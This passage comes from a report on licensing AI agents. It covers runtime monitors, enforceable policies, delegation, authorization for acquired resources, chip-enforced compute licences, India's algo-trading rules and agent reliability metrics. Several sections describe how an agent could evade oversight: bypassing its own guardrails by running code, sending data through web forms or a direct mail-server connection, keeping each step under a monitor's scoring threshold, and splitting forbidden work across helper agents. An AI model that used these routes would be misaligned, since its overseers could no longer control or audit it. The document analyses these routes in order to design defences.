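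The utility could reduce this drawback by splitting the work between two instances. One would read the register and output only a list of switches that must stay closed. The other, which has no access to the register, would write to the contractors.

### Actions that a monitor can see but not stop

Schneider recognised that a monitor can't stop the passage of time. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2013) generalised this point in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by dividing actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as clock ticks and hardware failures.

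A monitor can enforce a rule only if no permitted history can be followed by an action that breaks the rule and that the monitor cannot prevent. Let $H$ be the set of permitted histories and $O$ the set of actions that the monitor can observe but not prevent. Then for every history $h$ in $H$ and every action $a$ in $O$ that could come next, the longer history $ha$ must also be in $H$.

Basin and colleagues illustrate the condition with two rules about time:

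- **No login within three time units of a failure.** The monitor can't prevent failures or clock ticks, but neither of them breaks the rule. Only a login does, and the monitor can refuse logins. The rule is enforceable.
- **Every request must get a delivery within three time units.** After a request and three ticks without a delivery, nobody has broken the rule yet. The fourth tick breaks it, and the monitor can't stop a tick. The rule is unenforceable.

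Suppose the grid agent's emails leave through a contractor's web portal, and the utility gets a copy of each message but can't hold it back. The rule "no outside email after reading the register" allows the agent to read the register. The agent can then break the rule by sending an email, which the monitor can't prevent. The condition therefore fails, and the rule is unenforceable.

The only safe rule that the utility can enforce is to refuse the read, because if a rule permits the read, an email that the utility cannot stop could follow. But the grid agent would then decide whose power to cut off without knowing who is on a ventilator.

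What the monitor has to forbid depends on what it can see and what it can refuse:

| The register read | The outside email | Least restrictive safe rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor can refuse it | Monitor can refuse it | Refuse outside email after a read |
| Monitor only sees it | Monitor can refuse it | Refuse outside email after a read |
| Monitor can't see it | Monitor can refuse it | Refuse all outside email |
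| Monitor can refuse it | Monitor only sees it | Refuse the read |
| Monitor only sees it | Monitor only sees it | None; the monitor can only report the breach |

The third row shows that a deployer can get a wider scope for its agent, at the same level of safety, by giving the monitor a better view of the agent's actions. A monitor that can't observe what the agent reads must treat every email as unsafe, so the agent loses its email altogether.

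Basin and colleagues also proved that a rule is enforceable if it is a safety property that meets the condition on unpreventable actions, a computer can decide whether any given history is permitted, and doing nothing is permitted. Software can check in advance whether rules written as finite-state machines, like Schneider's two-state monitor, are enforceable, although the check may take very long for complicated rules. For some more expressive ways of writing rules, no general check exists. A licensor could reasonably require the check for every condition in a licence, and treat the conditions that fail as duties of the deployer instead of limits on the agent.

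### Closing the other channels

The utility would do better to bring the email under the monitor's control than to forbid the read, but this is difficult. Schneider points out that a rule against sending works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send a message, and some of these may lie deep inside the system. An agent with a web browser, for example, can send text by entering it in a search box, a support form or a calendar invitation.

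The monitor must also be out of the agent's reach. Many agents have guardrails in their own code, and an agent that can write and run code could in principle bypass them. It could also write a program that contacts a mail server directly instead of calling the email tool that the monitor watches. Kaptein and colleagues concede that their approach depends on keeping the agent inside an environment where this is impossible. For high-risk uses, they recommend that deployers restrict the agent's ability to run code or confine the code to a sandbox, a closed environment without direct access to the outside.

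Another solution is Fatmi's design, in which the monitor signs a permit for each approved action and the tool that carries out the action rejects any request without a valid permit. In his tests, all 10,000 calls that skipped the monitor failed. The procedure typically took about two milliseconds, much less time than a language model needs to choose its next step. But Fatmi ran the tests on one computer, with tools that he had equipped to demand permits. The utility could equip its substations in the same way, but not every web form on the internet, so it would have to restrict the agent to a list of approved sites.

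A capable agent might also learn how the monitor works and choose steps that each score low. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents don't do this, which in March 2026 they considered a reasonable but fragile assumption for current agents. The attack on Hugging Face four months later makes it much less reasonable. A rule that blocks an action outright is more robust against this tactic than a score with a threshold, because it gives the agent no threshold to stay under.

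### Authority that an agent passes on

An agent that starts helpers has to give them some of its authority. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats this delegation as a contract with conditions. For example, an employee might let an assistant read her mailbox, but only inside the company's network. The assistant may pass part of that authority to another agent, whose scope must be narrower. If $S_k$ is the scope of the agent at step $k$ of the chain, then $S_{k+1}$ must lie within $S_k$, so no helper can end up with more authority than the person who first delegated it.

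Common access tokens handle delegation and changing circumstances poorly. OAuth gives a program a token with a fixed list of permissions. If the program delegates to a second program and that one to a third, they need nested tokens. The contents of a token also don't change when circumstances do. Ibrahim and Li replace the token with a graph that records who has delegated what to whom and under which conditions. The system consults the graph at every request, so it can take account of a condition that no longer holds, for example because an employee's laptop has left the company network.

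Narrowing the scope at each step is necessary, but it doesn't prevent harmful sequences of permitted actions. The grid agent could start one helper that may only read the register and another that may only send email. Each has a narrower scope than the grid agent, but together they can leak the register. Kaptein and colleagues propose that when a helper finishes, the highest sensitivity level of the data it accessed should pass back to the agent that started it. That agent would then face the same restrictions as if it had read the register itself. They leave open what else should pass back and how to divide responsibility when a helper breaks a rule.

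An agent's authority can also lapse when the agent itself hasn't changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that assessors approved for normal markets. When a severe disruption hits, the assessment no longer applies, and the agent's limits should shrink even though its model and credentials are the same. Orders already in the queue are a particular danger. Shajari's system therefore numbers each version of the agent's authority. If a monitor approves an order under version 41 and the limits tighten before the order is sent, the version changes to 42, and a final check before sending rejects the order.

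The same could happen to the grid agent if a storm disabled half the lines after the monitor had approved a set of switching commands. The substations would need the current version number, which would be hard to get if the storm had also cut their communications. Shajari has tested the system only with a simulated broker.

### Authority that an agent acquires

An agent with a budget can buy things that give it new powers, such as cloud computers, accounts and passwords. Zhu and Wang (2026), of the company Accentrust, show in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* how a purchase can pass every check and still give an agent access outside its authorised scope. Suppose a task allows the agent to spend twenty dollars on one isolated computer that can only read data. The agent pays an acceptable price to an approved seller, and the order arrives. But the provider has set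 up the machine with administrator credentials and access to outside networks, which the task did not authorise.

A spending limit doesn't help, because some acquisitions are free. An agent could sign up for four free accounts under different names when its scope allows one. It could also get a refund and keep the password. Zhu and Wang therefore separate buying a resource from being allowed to use it:

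1. **Propose.** The agent requests a resource, and the system decides whether it may try to get it.
2. **Reserve.** The system sets aside the money or other means.
3. **Dispatch.** The order goes to the provider.
4. **Quarantine.** The resource arrives in a vault that the agent can't open.
5. **Resolve.** Software finds out from the provider what the resource can actually do.
6. **Activate.** A new check compares these powers with the agent's scope, including everything else the agent already holds.

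The agent gets a reference to the resource, never the password, and each use goes through an intermediary that checks authorisation again. The scope can also forbid combinations. For example, it might let an agent hold access to sensitive data or the ability to publish, but not both. For the grid agent, this would prevent the leak before any sequence of actions began.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no program can predict, for every system, whether an agent could ever obtain a given right. They described a system as a table of users, objects and rights, with rules for passing on rights and creating new users and objects. Such a system can imitate any computer, with the users serving as memory cells, the rights encoding the data and the rules carrying out the steps of a program. One can arrange the system so that an agent can obtain a particular right exactly when the imitated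 program halts. A program that could always predict whether an agent could obtain a right would therefore also predict whether any program halts, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

If nobody can create new users or objects, the table has a limited number of possible states, and a computer could in principle check them all. An agent that can open accounts and start other agents removes that limit, so checking every state is no longer possible in general.

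Zhu and Wang avoid the problem by restricting the agent to registered types of resource, for which the system can always decide whether an activation is within scope. If information is missing or ambiguous, the resource stays in quarantine. With these restrictions, they can prove that an active resource never gives the agent more authority than its scope allows, even after crashes, refunds or attempts to split one purchase into several. The proofs assume, among other things, that every acquisition and every use passes through the system, and that providers describe their products truthfully.

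In tests with five kinds of resource, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang chose these cases themselves, so the results show that the software follows its rules, but not how often real providers deliver something unexpected. The restriction to registered types would also hinder some agents more than others. A utility buys from a few known suppliers and could register them all, but the home assistant's owner may want it to sign up for a new restaurant's booking site that nobody has registered.

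### Deployed agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents from public information available at the end of 2025. They looked for details of monitoring, approval requirements, emergency stops and sandboxing, among other things. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it. According to the index's website, developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and 23 had no third-party testing.

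Missing documentation doesn't prove that the controls are missing. A company may monitor its agents closely and publish nothing about it, and Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents' behaviour. They invited the developers to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. Unlike these researchers, a licensor could refuse a licence until the developer answered.

The Index also suggests that human approval will rarely serve as the check on what agents do. It grades autonomy from level 1, where the user operates the agent, to level 5, where the user only watches. Browser agents work at levels 4 and 5, where users have little opportunity to intervene during a task. Business users set up their agents at levels 1 and 2, but the deployed agents often run at levels 3 to 5, and events can trigger them without human involvement. A person may have approved the set-up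 months before the agent takes a harmful action.

An agent that tends to stray from its scope could still be safe behind a check that covers every command, because any forbidden command would fail. But an agent that is good at attacking computer systems is more likely to find a channel that the utility forgot to close. If a developer's own tests showed that an agent tended to stray, the licensor might never find out, so the licensor would need a right to see the results.

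A monitor on the owner's computer is of little use to a licensor of the home assistant, since the owner can remove it. But the assistant's payments pass through a bank, which can refuse them. The bank sees only part of what the assistant does, and doesn't know, for instance, that it has just read a fraudulent invoice. Even so, the bank could set a lower payment limit for agents than for people if it could tell them apart. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents don't disclose by default that they are AI. According to the Index's website, some developers also design their agents to imitate human browsing and get past websites' barriers against bots. If the home assistant logs in with its owner's password and behaves like a person, the bank will give it the owner's limit.

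## Metering the agent's use of resources

A bank sees little of what a home assistant does, but it can still limit the assistant's spending because the assistant can't pay anyone without the bank. Metering applies the same idea to other resources that an agent needs.

Most proposals of this kind meter computation, since no agent can run without it. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the standard argument, which rests on three properties:

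- Computation is detectable. Large-scale AI often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
- It is excludable. A chip is a physical object, so its owner can refuse access to it, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold.
- It is quantifiable. People can measure it, report it and verify the reports.

A few companies also dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips, so a government has only a few firms to regulate.

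The argument is weaker for a single agent. Suppose each of the utility's forty instances makes a decision every five minutes and uses 5,000 tokens on it (tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). Together they would use about 1.7 billion tokens in thirty days. A typical model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters would perform about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, which is about forty thousand times as many. The grid agent would use too little power for anyone to find it by its power consumption.

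Chandra and colleagues argue that a deployed agent's tokens, running time and tool calls are still easy to count and withhold. This is true if a company hosts the model, because the company already counts them for billing, but not for the home assistant, which runs on its owner's computer.

### What to count

A licensor could meter an agent's use of resources in any of several units. A different party is best placed to count each unit, and every unit leaves the agent or its deployer some way to do more without using more of it.

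| Unit | Who can count it | How to do more with the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | The chip, or a cloud company that estimates them from chip-hours | Use a smaller or more efficient model |
| Tokens | Whoever runs the model | Use a larger model, which does more with each token |
| Running time | Whoever runs the computer | Use faster chips, or more of them at once |
| Tool calls | Software between the agent and its tools | Put many actions into one script |
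| Money | Banks, cloud companies and sellers | Use cheaper models and free services |

If the licence capped operations, the utility could switch from a model with 70 billion parameters to one with 7 billion and get ten times as many tokens, although its decisions might be worse. A cap on tokens would give the utility a reason to switch to the largest model it could afford. A licence that names the model prevents both switches, because a given model uses roughly the same number of operations for every token.

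An agent can also send work elsewhere. If the grid agent requests a forecast from another company's model, the computation runs on that company's chips, so the utility's meter doesn't record it. A cap on the utility's spending would cover a forecast it paid for, but not a free one.

Chandra and colleagues require the budget to be in a unit that hardware can meter, and list operations, tokens, running time and tool calls. Hardware probably can't meter tool calls. An AI chip multiplies numbers and doesn't distinguish results that form a command to a substation from any others, so software outside the chip would have to count the commands. The licensor may therefore need two meters, one on the chip for computation and one in the monitor for actions.

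### A licence that the chip enforces

The signed licence that Chandra and colleagues propose has four fields:

$$L = (\text{model},\ \beta,\ [t_{\text{start}}, t_{\text{end}}],\ \text{policy})$$

Here $\beta$ is the computation budget and the square brackets enclose the time window. The grid agent's licence could name one version of its model, 1.7 billion tokens, the month of March, and a policy that the model may run only in a sandbox. It would work as follows:

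1. Before March begins, the authority uses the residents' contributions to decide whether the agent may run and how large its budget is.
2. The authority signs the licence with its private key and sends it to the utility, which loads it onto the chip.
3. The governor on the chip checks the signature.
4. Each time the model runs, the governor subtracts the use from the remaining budget.
5. The governor also enforces the safety ceiling $\Gamma$, so that $\beta \leq \Gamma$ even if the authority signs a larger budget by mistake.
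6. When the budget or the month runs out, the device halts.
7. The chip reports which model ran and how much computation it used, and the authority considers this when it decides about April.

A signature alone doesn't stop the utility from loading the same licence onto ten chips and getting ten budgets. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which circuits on the chip generate random numbers and send them to the licensor. If each licence is valid only for the number that one chip has just produced, the utility can't copy it to another chip or reuse it next month.

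The design has a slow loop and a fast one. In the slow loop, people decide on a licence, sign it once per period, and deliver it by network or courier. In the fast loop, the governor checks every run of the model without contacting anyone. Chandra and colleagues insist on this separation. If the chip had to contact the authority before every run, the grid agent would slow down in normal times and stop whenever a storm cut the connection.

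But a chip that doesn't need to contact the authority also won't receive notice that a licence has been revoked. Suppose the authority signs the March licence and learns on 2 March that the agent is cutting off electricity to households with ventilators. The chip will accept the licence until the budget or the month runs out. The authority can order the utility to switch the agent off, but then it relies on the utility to obey, which the chip was supposed to make unnecessary. Daily licences would reduce the delay to a day, but the agent would halt whenever the authority failed to sign in time.

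Another problem is that the grid agent needs the most computation in an emergency. If a storm makes each instance decide every thirty seconds instead of every five minutes, the forty instances use ten times as many tokens, and the budget for March lasts three days. The chip would then halt the agent in the middle of the storm. Chandra and colleagues recommend that a halt be a pause with a review rather than an instant kill switch, but an exhausted budget leaves no time for a review. The authority could sign a reserve in advance for the utility to use in a declared emergency, provided the utility explains afterwards why it used it. The utility would still need a simpler controller to take over from the agent.

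### Who holds the signing key

The governor accepts any licence with a valid signature. It can't check whether anyone voted or whether the signer followed the result. If the key holder signed a licence for the grid agent, the agent would run even if every resident opposed it. Chandra and colleagues therefore treat whoever holds the key as the real authority. They suggest giving it to a regulator, an escrow agent, or several representatives who must sign together.

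If any two of three representatives can sign, a single thief or bribed official can't authorise the agent, and a single lost key doesn't stop it. The choice of representatives matters, because if the utility, the regulator and the residents have one key each, the utility and the regulator can outvote the residents every month.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed proposals for joint control of this kind over the training of large models, found no prototype and rated the idea speculative. One open question is what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. A week's delay may be acceptable for a training run, but not for a grid agent whose licence expires tonight.

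Petrie's design stores the authority's public key in memory that can't be changed after manufacture, so that the deployer can't substitute its own key. But this also makes it hard for the authority to replace the key if someone steals the matching private key.

### How much of the hardware exists

Chandra and colleagues write that researchers are already prototyping the hardware for such licences. Ansari is less optimistic. In April 2026 he rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He rated most of the parts that a signed licence needs "requires R&D", his term for mechanisms that are plausible but lack working prototypes.

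| Part of the scheme | What existed | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records and power to suspend accounts | In everyday commercial use | Currently deployable |
| Offline licensing: the chip checks a signature and counts down a budget | Circuit designs, and an Intel product that unlocks processor features by licence | Requires R&D for use against determined attackers; near-term if it builds on existing secure hardware |
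| On-chip guarantees: a protected processor enforces rules and a hard cap | Designs | Requires R&D |
| Workload attestation: the chip proves what it ran | Nvidia's H100 chip can sign reports about its own state | Requires R&D for a regulator to rely on it |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a prototype, since several components work separately. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, has keys fused into it at the factory. When it starts, it verifies that its firmware has a valid signature, and it can then send a signed report for another secure processor to check. It also has counters for operations, memory access and power use, but they were designed for debugging, and the owner can reach them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest of three possible meters against a hostile owner.

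The other two meters are new designs. Petrie would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each disabling a piece of essential circuitry when its allowance runs out. One block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a single "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. A single enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who gets through it has defeated the whole system. All the chip's traffic would also have to pass through this processor, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much that would slow the chip.

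A chip whose offline licence expires can be slowed instead of stopped. Ansari mentions a proposal from the RAND research institute in which the chip would continue at 1% of its speed. This would suit a chatbot better than the grid agent, which would need a hundred minutes for a decision that normally takes one. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Ramiah and colleagues (2025) propose giving each chip a finite number of operations and making its users apply for more. They expect hardware protection to be more robust than other methods but slower to develop.

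How much slower is uncertain. Ansari cites a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that the mechanism would take 18 months to four years to develop, followed by four more years before enough chips have it. Even if the leading chip firms had started when that estimate appeared, metered chips would not be widespread before 2029. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that data-centre chips already in circulation, some of which don't support attestation, will remain in use throughout the transition.

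Most of these designs are for training runs, which use hundreds or thousands of chips, but licensing an agent is a smaller problem. Ansari reports that Nvidia's secure mode worked on only one chip at a time, though Nvidia planned to extend it. He therefore thought it better suited to limited tasks than to whole training runs. The grid agent's model might fit on a single chip, so a licensor may be able to attest to some agents before it can do so for the training of the largest models.

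The required level of security also depends on who might attack the chip. Secure processors have a poor record against experts, and researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's SGX, for example. Ansari argues that perfect protection is unrealistic, so regulators should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections. This seems sufficient for the utility, which could lose its licence and a lot of money if an inspector found a broken seal.

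The licensor also doesn't have to wait for new chips if the utility rents its computers. A cloud company could stop serving the grid agent when the utility's account reaches the licensed budget, using the same systems it uses to cut off customers who don't pay. But a deployer could split its agent among several cloud companies, so that each sees only part of the use. The licence could forbid this by naming one host.

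### Does harm grow with use?

A budget limits how much an agent does, and the licensor hopes that it limits harm too. Let $p$ be the chance that a single action is harmful and $n$ the number of actions. If the actions are independent, the expected number of harmful acts is $np$, and the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$, the results are:

| Actions allowed | Expected harmful acts | Chance of at least one |
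|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 693 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |

Halving the budget from 10,000 actions to 5,000 halves the expected number of harmful acts, from ten to five, but hardly changes the chance of at least one. This is a good result if the harmful acts are bills sent to the wrong customers, because five wrong bills are half as bad as ten. But if a harmful act cuts off a hospital's power, the city will care mainly about the chance of even one. To reduce that chance to 1%, the licensor would have to limit the agent to ten actions, too few for it to be useful.

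Checking each command works better against seriously harmful acts. If the monitor stops 999 of every 1,000 harmful commands, $p$ falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million, and the agent can take 10,000 actions with about a 1% chance that any of them is harmful.

Chandra and colleagues recognise part of the problem, since they exclude consumer chatbots partly because the harm chatbots do isn't proportional to computation. But they rate grid allocation as fully scaled, which is right only for small harms such as giving one district slightly too little power every day.

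The calculation assumes that every action carries the same independent risk, but agents often fail in ways that don't fit this assumption. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model version misreads one type of meter, making one command in a hundred harmful, and a 90% chance that it makes no harmful errors. The expected number of harmful acts in 10,000 actions is again 10, but the chance of at least one is about 10%, whether the agent takes 10,000 actions or 5,000.

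In this case a small first budget is very useful because it forces a review before the agent can continue. If the licensor allows only 500 actions and the model is faulty, about five commands will go wrong, and someone will probably notice before the licensor signs the next licence. With 10,000 actions, about a hundred would go wrong before the next licence. A small budget helps much less if nobody examines the log, or if the agent behaves well until it has a larger one.

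A limit on computation can increase harm. An agent with half as many tokens could take half as many actions, or it could take the same number with less reasoning behind each. If less reasoning doubled the risk of a harmful act from 0.001 to 0.002 per action, the expected number of harmful acts over 10,000 actions would rise from 10 to 20. A licensor who wants the agent to take fewer actions should therefore meter actions rather than tokens.

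### What a fixed budget buys

Computation at run time also affects what an agent can do. Language models usually do better on hard problems when they can reason for longer or try several times. Suppose an agent that attacks computer systems succeeds in 1% of its attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. For tasks like this, where most attempts fail and the agent can tell when one has worked, a computation budget limits what the agent can achieve as well as how much it does.

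Ansari describes four loopholes, taken from Pistillo and Villalobos, in rules that apply above a certain amount of training computation. One is to train a model below the threshold and then let it compute for longer when people use it. A budget at run time would cover that extra computation, which is an argument for metering deployed agents as well as training.

A spending cap restricts an agent less over time because the same budget buys more. The price of running a language model of a given ability has fallen steeply since 2023, as developers have improved both models and chips. If a licence caps spending at the cost of a hundred attempts and the price then halves twice, the agent can make four hundred attempts under the same cap, and its chance of at least one success rises from 63% to 98%.

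A cap in tokens or operations isn't affected by prices, but it still allows more work when a better model achieves more with each token. A licence that names the model deals with this, because the utility needs a new licence to change models and the licensor can then recalculate the budget. Fixed thresholds in legislation are harder to correct. According to Ansari, the computation used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, while the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations has no formula for automatic adjustment.

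### Metered permission in India's stock markets

India uses metering to decide which trading software needs registration. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India, covers software that places orders for private investors. Many of these programs are much simpler than AI agents, but they pose a similar problem because they act quickly and without a person approving each step. Their orders reach the exchange through a broker, so both the broker and the exchange can count and refuse them.

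SEBI let a forum of brokers, working under the exchanges, set the threshold. Tiwari (2025), in *NSE issues compliance standards to regulate algo trading from August*, reported that the National Stock Exchange (NSE) set it at ten orders per second. According to the law firm Finsec Law Advisors, the threshold applies to each exchange separately. It matters only for investors who write their own software. Strategies from commercial vendors need registration at any speed, according to *NSE’s new algo trading circular* (2025), a summary by the broker Zerodha.

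| Software | Registration with the exchange | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's own, up to 10 orders per second | No | Orders come from a fixed internet address and carry a standard tag |
| Investor's own, above 10 orders per second | Yes, through the broker | Only the investor and close family may use it |
| Vendor's, with disclosed logic ("white box") | Yes | The exchange must approve changes |
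| Vendor's, with undisclosed logic ("black box") | Yes | The vendor registers as a research analyst, keeps a research report on the software, and registers it anew whenever its logic changes |

NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) confirm that every order sent through a broker's programming interface needs a tag, including orders below the threshold. In another circular, NSE announced that it would automatically reject orders with an invalid value in one digit of the tag. Each registered program has its own identifier, so an exchange can use a kill switch to stop one program without stopping the others.

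The ten-order threshold determines who must register, but it doesn't cap total use. NSE's regular session for shares lasts six and a quarter hours, so a program sending ten orders a second could place 225,000 orders in a day without registration. The threshold also doesn't account for the size of an order, and a single large order can ruin an investor. NSE reduces this risk by forbidding algorithms to place market orders, which execute at whatever price is available. A meter couldn't replace this ban, because the ban restricts the type of order rather than the amount of trading.

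A trading agent built on a language model would almost certainly count as a black box, because its user can't see or reproduce its reasoning. A vendor selling such an agent would have to register it again after any change in its logic. A new version of the underlying model would presumably count as such a change, and an agent that revised its own strategy daily would need a new registration each day. Requiring registration after every change, important or not, may be workable for a program that changes twice a year, but not for one that learns.

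India also has a rule that works like a short licence window. Financial Express' *April 1 new rules* (2026) reported that from 1 April 2026 investors who trade through these interfaces must log in manually with two-factor authentication every 24 hours. If the owner of a trading program dies or forgets about it, the program loses access within a day, without the broker or the exchange having to decide anything.

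Even these fairly simple rules took effect later than planned. SEBI wanted them to apply from August 2025, but brokers and vendors asked for more time to change their systems. SEBI (2025) then set a series of deadlines, and brokers who missed them could not add new retail clients for this kind of trading after 5 January 2026. The rules have applied to all brokers since April 2026.

The exemption for investors who write their own software has since become a loophole. In November, *Street signs* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that NSE had warned brokers and vendors against classifying ordinary investors as "tech-savvy", a category for people who use programming knowledge to develop algorithms. Brokers must get a signed statement in which each such client confirms that they qualify and gives up access to the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. It isn't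 obvious whether someone qualifies if an AI assistant wrote all the code. A broker that fails to get the statement may have to pay 5,000 rupees per client, up to 100,000 rupees, so the penalty stops rising at twenty clients.

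## Predicting behaviour before licensing and after changes

India's exchanges require vendors to re-register a black-box trading program whenever its logic changes, because tests of the old version are little guide to the new one. A licensor of AI agents faces a similar problem before issuing the first licence, because it must predict from tests how an agent will behave in use.

Test results usually come as a success rate, such as 80% of tasks solved. That figure doesn't show whether the agent solves the same tasks every time, whether people can predict which tasks it will fail, or how much damage its failures do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures that separate these properties from the success rate. Its categories come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators have long asked for more than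 good average performance.

### Average success and consistency

Two versions of the grid agent could attempt the same 100 simulated shortages several times each and both succeed 50% of the time. Version A might always solve the same 50 shortages and never the others, while version B might solve every shortage on half of its attempts.

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish them by outcome consistency:

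$$C = \frac{(2p_1 - 1)^2 + (2p_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2p_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

$T$ is the number of tasks. $p_1$ is the share of runs that succeed on the first task, $p_2$ is the share on the second, and so on. For version A, every share is 0 or 1, so every squared term is 1. For version B, every share is 0.5, so every squared term is 0.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
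| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |
| Shortages it solves at least once in five attempts | 50 | about 97 |
| Shortages it solves five times out of five | 50 | about 3 |

A licensor could license version A for the 50 kinds of shortage it handles, as long as the utility can recognise them before the agent acts. If nobody can describe how they differ from the other 50, the licensor can't specify them in the licence. The licensor couldn't license version B for any kind of shortage, but a dispatcher who checks every proposal and can ask for another might find it useful.

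The formula compares the variation between runs with the largest variation possible. A task with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25, so the score is $1 - p(1-p)/0.25 = (2p-1)^2$. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the research group's results site, the formula in the first version of the paper, from February 2026, overestimated the variance, so any task on which the runs disagreed scored 0. Under the corrected formula, four successes in five runs score 0.36. A regulation that had copied the earlier formula would have wrongly failed many agents.

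The corrected formula gives scores that are too high when there are few runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and five runs can't split evenly, so even version B would score about 0.2 on average. With 40 runs, it would score about 0.03.

They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. One is 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, many of which require browsing the web or reading files. In the other, τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The results below are for τ-bench and come from Princeton's pages on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku.

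| Model | Released | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Discrimination | Tasks without a rule violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.41 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.72 | 94% |

Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.76 for consistency mostly because it fails consistently, so a licensor has to read this measure together with the success rate. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the success rate rose by 19 points, but outcome consistency rose by only 0.03. Because the consistency score is an average across tasks, a licensor should also ask for the results for each task. A score of 0.83 could mean that 83% of the tasks always turn out the same way and the rest succeed half the time, or that every task has a success rate of about 95% or 5%.

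Consistency on one set of tasks is a poor guide to consistency on another. Princeton's page on GPT-5.5 includes a broader measure of consistency that also counts the agent's sequence of actions and its use of resources. The model scores 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on the other set. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks leave the agent fewer ways to proceed. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to solve a problem.

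Some of the variation comes from outside the task. Rabanser and colleagues switched off the random choice between words in models that allowed it, but runs still differed. Tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how busy the servers are, may change an answer. A licensor therefore can't rely on rerunning the agent with the same input to reconstruct a failure.

The agents coped well with technical faults, such as tools that timed out or returned errors. Several had more trouble when instructions contained typos, abbreviations or sentence fragments, even though the meaning was unchanged. An assessor who tests the grid agent only with carefully written instructions would miss this weakness, which matters because a dispatcher in the middle of a blackout won't write carefully.

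METR's time horizon estimates show how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths, and extending that curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That extrapolation goes far beyond what the data can support, but it shows why a long 50% horizon is weak evidence that an agent is reliable enough to license. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

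A time horizon averages over different tasks, so it doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. An agent with an 80% success rate on half-hour tasks might solve the same four out of five every time, or a different four each day.

### Knowing when the agent will fail, and how badly

An agent that recognises its own likely failures can hand those cases to a person. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by asking each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. An agent is well calibrated if these ratings match how often it succeeds, for example if it succeeds on 70% of the tasks it rates at 70.

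An agent that gives every task a confidence rating of 70 and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings give no warning of which tasks it will fail. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.57, which is close to guessing, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.41, which means it tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

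Recent models are clearly better calibrated, apparently because developers have taught them how often they fail. Their ability to tell which tasks they will fail (discrimination) has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

The ratings also came after the agent had acted. That is soon enough for a research report that someone will read before using it, but too late for the grid agent, because its command has already reached the substation. A licensor would have to test whether the agent's confidence before a command predicts the result, and these experiments didn't test that.

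Severity matters separately from frequency. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of their tasks. When the first fails, it misnames a folder, whereas the second permanently deletes documents. To tell such agents apart, they calculate

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{violation}) \times E(\text{severity} \mid \text{violation})$$

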